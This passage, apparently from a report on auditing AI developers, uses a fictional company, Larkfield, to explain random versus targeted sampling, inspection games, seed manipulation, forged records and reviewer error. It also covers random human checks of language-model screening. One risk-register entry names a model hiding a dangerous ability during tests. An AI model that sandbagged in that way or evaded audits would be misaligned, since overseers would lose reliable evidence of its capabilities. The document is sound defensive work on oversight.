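The bias is the average distance from the true figure over 20 simulations, and the spread is the standard deviation. In theory, the random audits and Adaptive Bin Sampling have no bias, so the small bias values in their rows are due to chance.

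An agency that stopped random audits would find the most unpaid tax, but its estimate of total underpaid tax would be off by 16.4 percent on average. That is about $72 billion of the $441 billion the IRS estimated at the time. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost removes this bias and brings in only 5 to 7 percent less revenue, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates vary widely from one simulation to the next. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 25 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the mixture of top predictions and random audits that uses a model's estimate. For a single year, the biased estimate is therefore usually closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. The main argument for this view is that more audits reduce the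 spread, but a bias can persist however many audits the agency does, and the agency can't measure it without some random audits.

Larkfield's auditors can run only dozens of tests, compared with hundreds for the IRS, and unlike the IRS they have no earlier results to show them what predicts failure. A take-all group and a separate random sample will usually serve them better than unequal chances of selection. Unequal chances are more useful to a regulator that audits many developers every year and can check how well its scores predict failures.

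### When a language model reads every file

All of these methods assume that testing is expensive. But a language model could read Larkfield's 600 incident files in an afternoon. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use such models, says they allow auditors to test whole populations. If every file can be read, the auditors might not need a sample.

Auditors don't need to sample when a model can read every file and the test only compares dates. Whether staff found the real cause of an incident is a matter of judgement, though, and the model will get some files wrong. Reading every file removes sampling risk but not nonsampling risk, and the model's output doesn't show how large the nonsampling risk is.

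Suppose the model flags 40 of the 600 files, and the auditors check all 40 and confirm 30 failures. They know that a quarter of the flags were false alarms, but not how many of the other 560 files are defective. To estimate that number, they draw 59 of those files at random and test them thoroughly. If all 59 pass, they can be 95 percent confident that the model missed at most 26 failures, so it may have caught only 30 of 56.

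*PaperAnchor* (2026) reports such misses in an audit of numbers that AI systems had added to or changed in research drafts. By one human checker's judgement, an AI agent that audited the numbers caught only 2 of 13 errors, while a program that recalculated them caught 11. When the auditors can turn a test into a calculation, they should run the calculation before asking a model for its assessment.

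Researchers who use language models to screen academic papers have started to check the rejected ones in this way. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a model rejected 2,343 papers on a second reading. The team drew 150 of them at random, including 60 that the model had rejected with only medium confidence, and flagged 9 of those 60 for review. The team restored 12 papers after further screening.

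Agreement between several readings is weaker evidence than a random check. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening procedures all dropped the same 209 papers. A later run with a different setup kept 13 of them, and 2 of those 13 deserved a full reading. The rest were not checked, so nobody knows how many more deserved one.

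The random check also has to be large enough for the number of records. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) reports that a review of 200 of the 980,323 rejected papers found none that belonged in the study. If those 200 had been a simple random sample, up to 1.5 percent of the rejected papers, or about 14,600, could still have belonged.

Inverse weighting matters here too. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded papers, with at least two from each of 41 categories, and restored 7. Applying that rate to the 469 unchecked papers would give 27 more wrongly excluded papers. The published estimate is about 21, probably because it corrects for the minimum of two, which overrepresented small categories in the sample.

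The auditors can also use the model's verdicts to sharpen their estimate. They start with the number of files the model fails and correct it with a random human check:

estimated failures = files the model fails + sum of (human result − model result)/*p* over the checked files

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Suppose the model fails 40 of the 600 files, and humans check a random tenth. They find three defective files that the model passed and one sound file that it failed. The correction is (3 − 1)/0.1 = 20, so the estimate is 60. This is unbiased however bad the model is, for the same reason as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and a good model makes the corrections small and the estimate more precise.

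In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine this correction with a confidence sequence. In simulations, their intervals remained valid when all the AI judges were biased in the same direction, when the judges' errors were strongly correlated and when the judges all failed on the same 8 percent of items. The validity comes from humans checking randomly selected items, so adding AI judges can't replace those checks.

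In the simulations, sending people the files on which the AI judges disagreed took markedly more human checks than giving every file the same chance of selection. A rule that used earlier checks to learn where human verdicts were hardest to predict saved about 10 percent of the checks.

With real data, the savings were large only compared with similar methods. Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human verdicts to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often an AI judge agreed with people about which chatbot answer was better. The best competing method needed about 1,100, but by the usual formula, a plain random sample of fixed size would need only about 360. An auditor who doesn't need to stop early is better off fixing the sample size in advance.

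People also miss errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of clinical notes written by AI, cites a company's finding that unaided clinicians saw errors in 6.2 percent of notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent. Some of the reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, but a quick human reading is still not a reliable standard. Larkfield's auditors should test the sampled files against logs and settings, without knowing what the model concluded.

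Even a careful random check can reliably detect misses only if they are fairly common. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, an automatic scan excluded about 472 million before Claude read the rest. If people had checked 3,000 of the excluded transcripts at random and found nothing relevant, up to about 470,000 relevant ones could still have been among them. Auditors can plant invented cases to learn how well a model detects rare and serious ones. If the model finds all of 59 different planted cases, auditors can be 95 percent confident that it would find at least 95 percent of cases of the same kind. Real incidents may look different from the invented ones, though.

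## Selection the audited company can predict

The calculations so far assume that Larkfield's failures don't depend on what the auditors decide to test. But Larkfield writes the risk scores, and after one audit its staff will know how the auditors use them. Anyone who wants to hide a failure can then try to keep it out of the sample.

Suppose the auditors always test the ten entries with the highest residual scores, and an entry needs a score of at least 9 to make the top ten. Entry 33, the risk that a model hides a dangerous ability during tests, scores 15 (a likelihood of 3 times a severity of 5). If its owner lowers the likelihood to 1, the score falls to 5 and the auditors skip the entry. Likelihood is a matter of judgement, so the auditors would find it hard to prove that the owner lowered it to avoid the test.

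People also adapt to audits without falsifying anything. In *Distortion by Audit* (2023), Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz studied public purchasing in Chile. Auditors there ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many infractions. Audits led officials to hold fewer auctions, which reduced competition among suppliers. The officials saw the consequences of an infraction as severe, so they had good reason to avoid auctions, which had more rules to break.

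### Ten deviations below the top ten

Suppose the controls in ten of the 80 register entries don't work, the auditors can test ten entries, and Larkfield knows their selection rule. The table shows the chance that the auditors find at least one of the ten deviations.

| Entries the auditors test | Larkfield hides all ten below the top ten | Larkfield scatters them at random | All ten are in the top ten |
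|---|---|---|---|
| The top ten | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| The top five, and five random ones from the other 75 | 52% | 76% | 100% |
| Ten random ones from all 80 | 76% | 76% | 76% |

A random sample of ten entries includes none of the ten deviations with probability C(70, 10)/C(80, 10), or 24 percent, which leaves a 76 percent chance of finding at least one. Under the mixed rule, only the five random tests can find a deviation, and they miss all ten with probability C(65, 5)/C(75, 5), or 48 percent.

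If the auditors draw all ten entries at random, they have a 76 percent chance of including at least one deviation, wherever Larkfield puts its deviations. No other rule for choosing ten entries can guarantee a better chance, because Larkfield can scatter the deviations at random, and then any ten entries have the same 76 percent chance of including at least one.

The table treats all deviations as equally important, so the auditors still need a take-all group for the most dangerous entries. They can define this group by subject, such as every entry about stolen weights, so that Larkfield can't remove an entry by rescoring it.

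### Why the best rule includes chance

The register example is a small case of an inspection game, a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and someone who gains by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control work in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

In general, the inspector's best selection rule includes chance when the company knows the rule. A company that knows exactly where the inspector will look will commit its violations elsewhere, and an inspector who knows exactly where the violations are will look there. Because each side can exploit a fixed choice by the other, both choose partly at random in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its plan.

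von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this for an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are time periods, and an opponent who can see each inspection take place. If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of periods equally likely. For example, suppose Larkfield's auditors visit during the year to test nine of the 52 weekly reviews that entry 17 relies on. They should test the first week with a probability of 9/52, or 17 percent. If they do, the probability for the second week is 8/51, and if they don't, it is 9/51.

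A fine makes it more attractive for the company to wait until the inspection is over before committing a violation, so the inspector should leave the inspection until the last month more often. For example, if there is one inspection in twelve months and the fine is as large as the gain from a violation, the inspector should come in each of the first eleven months with a probability of 1/13 and in the last month with a probability of 2/13.

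The proof assumes that an inspection always exposes an ongoing violation, that the company gains from an undetected violation, and that it would rather comply than get caught. In another version of the game, the inspector also commits to the inspection probabilities in advance and the company can verify them. The company then complies as long as any inspections are left, because the inspector could make violations unprofitable by raising the probability of inspection very slightly. Once none are left, it breaks the rule whenever it can gain by it. Larkfield's auditors should therefore avoid letting the company know in September that they have finished for the year.

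Auditors can publish their selection rule, including the probabilities, as long as nobody can predict the outcome of the draw. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission. They argue that an audit method, like an encryption method, should still work when everyone knows it.

### Basing the chance of a test on the company's claims

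The auditors can also set higher probabilities for the claims that benefit the company most. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use the example of an American benefit for people who report less than $2,000 in assets. Applicants can gain by understating their assets, and the agency can check only some of them. On average, a false report earns the gain minus the chance of an audit times the penalty. It therefore doesn't pay if

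chance of an audit ≥ gain / penalty

In a risk register, the false report would be a claim that controls have lowered a risk. Suppose Larkfield's gain from such a claim is proportional to the gap between the inherent and residual scores, and it loses the equivalent of 40 points if the auditors find the claim is false. To deter a false claim, entry 9, with a gap of 20, needs a 50 percent chance of being tested, entry 17 needs 30 percent, and entry 52 needs 5 percent. Larkfield claims no reduction for entry 33, so there is no false claim to deter, but the auditors may want to test it because its residual score is high.

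If these probabilities add up to more than ten tests across the register, the auditors need either more time or a larger penalty. Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the gain and that an audit always reveals a false report. Their model also assumes many applicants who each act alone, so it fits a regulator overseeing many developers better than an audit of one company's register.

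### Drawing the sample so that nobody can steer it

A random draw protects the auditors only if nobody can influence it. Suppose Larkfield supplies the seed for the random number generator and knows where its ten deviations are. About 24 percent of seeds produce a sample that misses all ten, so the company would need only about four tries on average to find one. The same trick would work for an auditor who wanted to spare a client embarrassment. The order of the steps therefore matters:

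1. The auditors check the list against independent sources, keep their own copy and send a fingerprint of the file to the board. If anyone changes the list later, the fingerprint will no longer match.
2. They write down how they will number the items, how many they will draw and which generator they will use.
3. Only then does anyone choose the seed. It can come from a public event that neither side controls, such as the next national lottery draw, or from a third party such as a regulator.
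4. The auditors run the generator.

If Larkfield knew the seed before it handed over the list, it could put its best records in the positions the generator would select. Von Stengel describes a similar safeguard for inspections, a "roulette wheel" or other device whose probabilities the inspected party can verify. A treaty could set how often inspections happen and leave their timing to a public device of this kind.

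The auditors should tell staff which items they drew as late as possible. Staff need to know which week the auditors are coming so the right people are available, but they don't need the file numbers until the auditors are ready to read the files. Under the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues for audits of AI research, staff would learn of their selection only when the auditors scheduled the meeting, and would have too little time to fill gaps in their understanding. If they missed the deadline, the work would go on hold. The IAF rule for companies with many sites lets certifiers choose the sites after auditing the central function, which also gives the sites less warning.

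Before announcing the selection, the auditors should make a read-only copy of every record, drawn or not. Otherwise, someone at Larkfield could change the date of the committee's approval in release record 12 from March 9, a day after deployment, to March 7 without the auditors noticing.

They also need a rule against swapping items, because otherwise a company could "lose" every defective file in the sample and always get a clean result. Suppose the auditors draw 59 incident files, Larkfield can't find one of them, and the other 58 pass. If the auditors accept a replacement that also passes, they will report an upper limit of about 5 percent on the deviation rate, whatever the missing file contained. If they count the missing file as a deviation, the limit rises to about 8 percent.

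### Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat

Even a perfectly drawn sample is useless if the auditors misreport what they find, and auditors whom the company chooses and pays have a reason to misreport. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed this with private auditors, whom industrial plants had to hire to measure their pollution. It ran alongside the experiment on random inspections by the state's pollution regulator.

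Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the existing audit system produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants in the comparison group exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported that 73 percent of the plants were just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19 percent there. An audit usually sold for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

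The sample consisted of 473 plants over two years. The researchers assigned 233 at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, compared with the usual price of about $480.
- Engineers re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
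- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to those of the engineers earned more.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some of them worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining. The plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to face harsh penalties. The regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

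The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised the pay. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, and some auditors continued to misreport. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the drop in average pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

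The White House accord allows AI developers to choose and pay their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Independent re-checks would be easier to introduce. Suppose Larkfield's auditors test 40 items and wrongly pass five. If someone independent repeated eight of the 40 tests, chosen at random, they would have a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the five.

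### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government has used random selection on a much larger scale, drawing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Mayors know about the lottery but can't predict whether their town will be next. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made later legal action 20 percent more likely. The study covered 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. From a model fitted to the data, Avis, Ferraz and Finan concluded that the audits worked mostly by making politicians more afraid of consequences other than losing an election.

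Litschig and Zamboni (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, studied an experiment that temporarily raised some municipalities' annual chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of audited procurement money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points. But they found no evidence that the quality of health services improved, or that officials more closely followed the rules on who could receive cash transfers.

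The effect also depended on who faced the consequences. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that the audits helped remove corrupt politicians from office, but among bureaucrats they improved only management practices in the short run, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. At Larkfield, an audit might likewise change the behaviour of executives who answer to the board but have little effect on the staff who fill in the files.

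### Forged records and missing penalties

Random selection doesn't help if the auditors open a defective record and believe it. Suppose that, months before the audit, someone changed the date in record 12 and also altered the deployment log. The auditors would receive a copy with the forged dates and pass the record, whether they had chosen it at random or for its risk.

In the register example, ten random tests had a 76 percent chance of finding a deviation, assuming the auditors recognised every deviation they tested. If Larkfield has disguised its deviations so well that the auditors recognise only one in five, the chance falls to 23 percent. If they recognise none, even testing all 80 entries would find no deviations.

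Audits have a weak record against deliberate fraud. Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years before the fraud came to light in 2001. The United States responded with the law that created the PCAOB. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the country's financial regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

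Brundage and colleagues think only an audit at their highest level of assurance, which is not yet achievable, could rule out serious deception by an AI developer. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them. Larkfield's auditors can make forgery harder by comparing records with sources that the forger would also have to change, such as a cloud provider's bills. They can also interview staff separately and read anonymous reports from employees, since someone has usually witnessed a forgery.

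Even when auditors can recognise every false record, the threat of an audit deters a company only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose Larkfield would save $1 million by skipping one control, and the auditors have a 12.5 percent chance of testing it. The penalty must then be at least $8 million to make skipping it unprofitable. Pausing a model's release might cost Larkfield that much, but a critical paragraph in a confidential report probably wouldn't.

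In the model by Blocki and colleagues, harsh penalties also harm the hospital because employees who work in fear are less productive. At an AI developer, staff who fear punishment for every incident may stop opening incident files. The board can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than honest mistakes.

### If most failures are careless

Defenders of targeted selection can reply that most failures are careless, and that people who aren't hiding anything don't change their behavior because of the selection rule. The misconfigured connection in Anthropic's tests and the tools missing from the IRS's inventory both fit this view. If carelessness is the main problem, auditors should look where a failure would do the most harm.

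The reply is stronger than the table of hidden deviations suggests. In the earlier example, the ten most dangerous entries accounted for 70 percent of the harm that failed controls could cause, while ten random entries covered 12.5 percent on average. Let *q* be the probability that Larkfield is hiding its failures, and suppose that the top ten entries cover none of the harm if it is. Targeting then covers 70 × (1 − *q*) percent of the harm on average, which is more than 12.5 percent unless *q* is above 82 percent, and few auditors would start with that much suspicion.

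But *q* depends on the selection rule. If Larkfield knows that the auditors will never test anything ranked below tenth, it can hide a failure there without the audit detecting it, so even a company that started out honest has less reason to maintain those controls. Careless staff may also let them lapse without meaning to deceive anyone, because people tend to neglect work that nobody checks.

A few random tests remove that certainty but moderately reduce the share of possible harm that the audit covers. Suppose the top five entries account for 45 percent of the possible harm and the top ten for 70 percent. If Larkfield is honest, testing the top five and five random entries from the other 75 covers about 49 percent on average. But this gives the auditors a 52 percent chance of finding at least one of ten hidden deviations that they would be certain to miss if they tested only the top ten.

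## What counts as a failure and what the auditor can then say

A 52 percent chance of finding a hidden deviation is useful only if the auditors have decided what counts as a deviation. Three of Larkfield's 30 release records show why they need a definition. In record 5, one member of the release committee never signed the approval, though the minutes show that she voted for it. In record 12, the committee approved the model on March 9, a day after deployment began. Record 21 has every signature and its dates are in order, but nobody ran the dangerous-capability test that the framework requires.

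An auditor who checks only signatures will fail record 5 and pass the other two. An auditor who checks only dates will fail record 12, and one who looks only for the test report will fail record 21. The sampling formulas are the same whatever the auditors look for. A clean random sample of 59 incident files supports a limit of about 5 percent on the deviation rate, even if the test was only whether each file had a closing date. Readers therefore need to know what counted as a deviation before they can interpret the sample size.

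### Why the three records should not count equally

Suppose the auditors count any departure from the framework as one deviation. In the first year, six of the 30 releases lack a signature and nothing else is wrong, so the deviation rate is 20 percent. In the second year, Larkfield collects every signature but releases one model without the dangerous-capability test. The rate falls to 3.3 percent, below a tolerable rate of 5 percent, even though skipping the test is far more serious than missing the signatures.

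The auditors can avoid this by testing each requirement separately and reporting a failure rate for each. If they check 59 incident files against three requirements and find no failures, the upper limit on each failure rate is 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. To have 95 percent confidence that all three limits hold at once, the auditors need to raise each limit to 6.7 percent.

They can also sort requirements by severity and set a different tolerable failure rate for each class. They might accept up to 10 percent of records with a missing signature and 5 percent with a late approval, but no release without a dangerous-capability test. A failure's class can depend on the facts. If the test report in record 12 describes an earlier version of the model, nobody tested the version that Larkfield deployed, and the record has the same fault as record 21.

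For the most serious class, one failure can decide the result, so a small sample is not enough. If the auditors drew five of the 30 release records at random, they would have only a one in six chance of including record 21. They should check critical requirements in every record. This can be quick, because a program can list every deployed model whose fingerprint appears in no test report, though a person still has to judge whether the tests were any good.

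When the auditors write down their definition of a failure beforehand, they should also state whether other evidence can replace a missing document. If they decide only after reading record 5 that minutes can replace a signature, readers may suspect that the auditors adjusted the test to fit the result.

### Materiality thresholds in platform audits

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors set a materiality threshold for each obligation before testing. The European Commission says this threshold applies to deviations "individually or aggregated", so one serious failure can be enough to exceed it.

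EY mostly expressed this threshold in numbers in its 2025 audit report on Google's app store (Google, 2025). Google failed an obligation if a control was effective for less than 95 percent of the year, if the actual or projected error was above 5 percent, or if there was an "other material qualitative variance". A classifier at Larkfield could be switched off for 18 days, or 5 percent of the year, and still meet the numerical test, although one day might be enough for a user to get help with an attack on a water utility. The auditors would have to rely on the qualitative criterion, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

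Auditors also choose different thresholds. EY applied the 95 and 5 percent limits even to the duty to give authorities a single point of contact. In the report that X (2025) published, the audit firm BDO applied no materiality threshold to the same duty because of its nature, presumably meaning that a company either has a contact point or does not.

The audited company also influences the definition of failure. Under the Commission's rules, auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) welcomes the disclosure of these benchmarks in the audit reports. One Google benchmark covers the duty to let users communicate "rapidly" with the company. Google considers this duty met if the required steps don't hinder users from submitting a message, however long a reply takes.

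DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares the audit reports on eight platforms' tools for labelling commercial posts. All eight passed, although their auditors seem to have understood the obligation differently and tested it with varying rigour. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that, for the broader duties on systemic risk, auditors largely checked that companies had documented their processes. A company would fail such a test if it had no risk assessment, but could pass with a poor one. Larkfield's auditors face the same problem if they take their criteria only from the company's safety framework, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

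### Three grades of opinion

Platform auditors give each obligation one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditors have remarks on its benchmarks or recommend improvements. "Negative" means it did not comply. The overall opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative.

In the second round of audits, 79 percent of conclusions on individual obligations were positive, 15 percent were positive with comments and 6 percent were negative, according to KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms itself. But Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions, one positive and one positive with comments. This would be expected under the rule that one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. BDO's report on X covers 75 obligations. If a company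 had a 6 percent chance of failing each, independently of the others, it would avoid a negative overall opinion only about 1 percent of the time. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish one platform from another, since failing a minor obligation makes it negative just as failing a major one does.

EY restores some of the lost detail. It divides negative conclusions into partial and full noncompliance, and marks partial failures that the company has since remedied. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because it could not reach a conclusion on ten provisions while the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. It would otherwise have given a "positive with comments". X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, had issued negative opinions in areas under investigation. A reader who sees only the grade cannot tell whether the auditors found a failure or were unable to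 test for one.

BDO also lists 14 obligations for which it assessed only the design of X's processes, because no relevant event occurred during the period. Larkfield's auditors would be in the same position if the company had a procedure for responding to theft of its model weights but none had been stolen. They could report that the procedure was well designed, but not that it worked.

### Nonconformities in multi-site certification

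In management system certification, a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. It is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and several minor ones on the same issue can together amount to a major one. Under the IAF rule for organisations with many sites, a major nonconformity at any site blocks the certificate for all sites until the organisation has taken satisfactory corrective action. The organisation can't avoid this by dropping the problem site from its application.

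After any nonconformity, major or minor, the organisation must also find out whether other sites could have the same weakness. If so, it corrects the problem at the central function and at every affected site. If not, it must justify limiting the correction to one site. The certifier increases the size or frequency of its sample until it is satisfied that the organisation has regained control.

At Larkfield, the auditors would ask why nobody had tested the model in record 21. If staff had copied the paperwork from an earlier release, the auditors would look for other releases with copied paperwork. They should report these extra records separately from the random sample.

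### A rule for rare and severe risks

The certifiers' rule is the better model for rare, severe AI risks. A 5 percent threshold suits frequent failures that each do limited harm, such as incident files that staff close a few days late, but few people would accept an untested model in one of every twenty releases.

Under the certifiers' rule, a single failure can block a certificate only if someone finds it. If 17 of 1,700 branches had a major nonconformity and the certifier chose all 42 of its visits at random, it would have about a 35 percent chance of visiting at least one of the 17. AI auditors should therefore check every item against the critical requirements, as well as applying the rule. They also need to keep the list of critical failures short, or almost every developer will fail, as almost every platform does under the Digital Services Act.

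A rule this strict gives both the company and the certifier a reason to call a major failure minor, because otherwise the company could lose its certificate and the certifier could lose a client. Written definitions of "major" and "minor" leave less room for this, and someone independent could also re-grade a random selection of the failures.

A failure still counts after the company corrects it. Larkfield could run the missing test after the audit and find no dangerous capability. The auditors should still report that Larkfield deployed the model without knowing this, because the control had failed and the good result was luck.

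### Deviations that the reviewer misses

The limits so far also assume that the auditors recognise every deviation in the files they open. Let *s* be the share of deviations that a reviewer notices, and *f* the deviation rate in a large population. A randomly drawn file then leads to a reported deviation with probability *sf*, and the chance that the reviewer reports none in *n* files is

(1 − *sf*)^*n*

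If the reviewer notices 70 percent of deviations and the true rate is 5 percent, *sf* is 3.5 percent. The reviewer then needs 85 files to bring the chance of a falsely clean sample below 5 percent, compared with 59 for a perfect reviewer. The table gives the figures for other reviewers, at 95 percent confidence.

| Deviations the reviewer notices | Clean sample needed for a 5% limit | Limit after 59 apparently clean files |
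|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 66 | 5.5% |
| 70% | 85 | 7.1% |
| 50% | 119 | 9.9% |

A larger sample helps only if every deviation has some chance of being noticed, so it cannot make up for a check that the reviewer never does.

Auditors can estimate *s* by planting files with known faults, as they would to test a language model. If a reviewer notices the faults in 14 of 20 such files, the best estimate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. An auditor who planned for the lower end would need 130 clean files instead of the 85 needed at 70 percent.

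### Double review and agreement

A second reviewer can catch some of what the first misses. Sekwenz and colleagues propose that at least two people independently judge each item in a platform audit, with a team of experts settling disagreements. If each of two reviewers notices 70 percent of deviations and their misses are independent, together they notice 91 percent (1 − 0.3²). The auditors then need 65 files for the 5 percent limit.

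Reading 65 files twice takes 130 readings, while a single reviewer would need only 85. If the auditors only want to put an upper limit on the deviation rate, reading more files once takes less work. Double review is more useful for release records and severe incidents, where the auditors already test every item and cannot add more.

The second reviewer should see the files that passed as well as those that failed. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a chance to correct factual errors in draft findings, which is fair. But Larkfield will object if the auditors wrongly fail a file and has little reason to object if they wrongly pass one. If nobody else checks the passed files, the corrections will mostly lower the deviation rate.

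Simple agreement between reviewers is a misleading measure when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 50 files. They both pass 45 and both fail one, and each also fails two files that the other passes. They agree on 46 of the 50, or 92 percent. But since each passes 94 percent of the files, they would agree on 88.7 percent by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that Sekwenz and colleagues suggest, corrects for this:

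κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, agreement corrected for chance is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another suggested measure, is based on the same idea but can handle more than two reviewers and missing judgements.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many deviations both reviewers missed. Each reviewer found three, and only one of them was found by both. If all of them are real and the reviewers work independently, each seems to notice about a third of the deviations. That suggests a total of nine (3 × 3/1), of which the reviewers found five and missed four. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single shared file, but it is reason enough for the auditors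 not to report five as the total.

Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of audits partly by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The two conflicting reviews of New York's bias audits would do badly on this measure. But agreement doesn't prove that the auditors are right, because they may make the same mistake.

### Levels of assurance

The level of assurance describes how confident the auditors are after all their work, including interviews and technical tests. For limited assurance, they do less work and usually report that nothing came to their attention to suggest a failure. For reasonable assurance, they do enough to state that the company complied. The Digital Services Act audits require reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as "high but not absolute". The Commission attaches no percentage to it, so reasonable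 assurance is not the same as 95 percent confidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI developers.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one AI system, and the company's own statements | Differences between documents and actual practice |
| 2 (moderate) | Months or more | Internal records, interviews and repeats of some of the company's tests | Problems in systems or processes they did not sample |
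| 3 (high) | Several years | Access to everything, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Checks of hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The definitions of these levels mention samples but set no sample size, selection method or confidence level. At level 2, for example, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations and assume that the areas they sample are representative. A random draw would let them calculate a limit on the failure rate instead. Under the current definition, a level 2 conclusion about release records could be based on five records that the company suggested or on all 30.

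The assurance levels mainly concern how deeply the auditors look and how much they take on trust, while the upper bound concerns the records they did not open. A large random sample of forged files supports a tight upper bound but provides little assurance. Larkfield's four-week audit is too short for level 2, however well the auditors draw their samples. Readers therefore need both the assurance level and the upper bound.

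### Model wordings

The next table gives a defensible wording for each kind of sample, next to one that claims too much.

| Selection | Defensible wording | Overclaiming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | We tested the ten register entries with the highest residual scores, as rated by Larkfield. The controls in all ten worked as described. We did not test the other 70 entries and draw no conclusion about them. | We tested Larkfield's top risks and found that it manages its risks effectively. |
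| Random | We drew 59 of the 600 incident files at random and found no deviations, as defined in the appendix. If we recognised every deviation in those files, we can be 95 percent confident that at most 28 of the 600 files fail the same test. | There is a 95 percent probability that Larkfield handles at least 95 percent of its incidents properly. |
| Combined | We tested all 20 incident files that Larkfield rated severe, and 3 failed. We drew 59 of the other 580 at random, and none failed. On the same condition, we can be 95 percent confident that at most 27 of those 580 fail. | We tested 79 incident files, including all the severe ones, and 96 percent passed. |

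The first overclaim applies a result for ten entries to the whole register and relies on the company's ranking of its own risks. The second is based on a misreading of the confidence level and applies a finding about files to incidents, some of which may have no file. In the third, every number is correct, but the pooled rate does not show that 15 percent of the severe files failed.

If the auditors find a critical failure, they should report it before any percentage. They might write that Larkfield deployed one of its 30 models without the required dangerous-capability test, and that its release control therefore failed during the year.

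### What the report must disclose

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the scope and any exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. If a conclusion rests on a sample, the report also has to disclose:

- which list the auditors sampled, what period it covers, how they checked that it was complete and how many items they found missing;
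- how they defined a deviation, its severity classes and the tolerable rates, and whether they changed any of these after testing began;
- how they selected the items, who chose the random seed and when, and which items they selected for their risk;
- how many items they planned to test and how many they tested, including any that the company could not produce;
- the results for each part of the sample and each severity class, with the confidence level and upper bound for the random part;
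- how many people reviewed each item, how often they agreed and what share of known faults they noticed, if anyone measured it;
- which facts the auditors checked themselves and which they accepted from the company;
- what they could not test, and why;
- who chose and paid the auditors;
- which changes would make the conclusion out of date, such as a new release committee.

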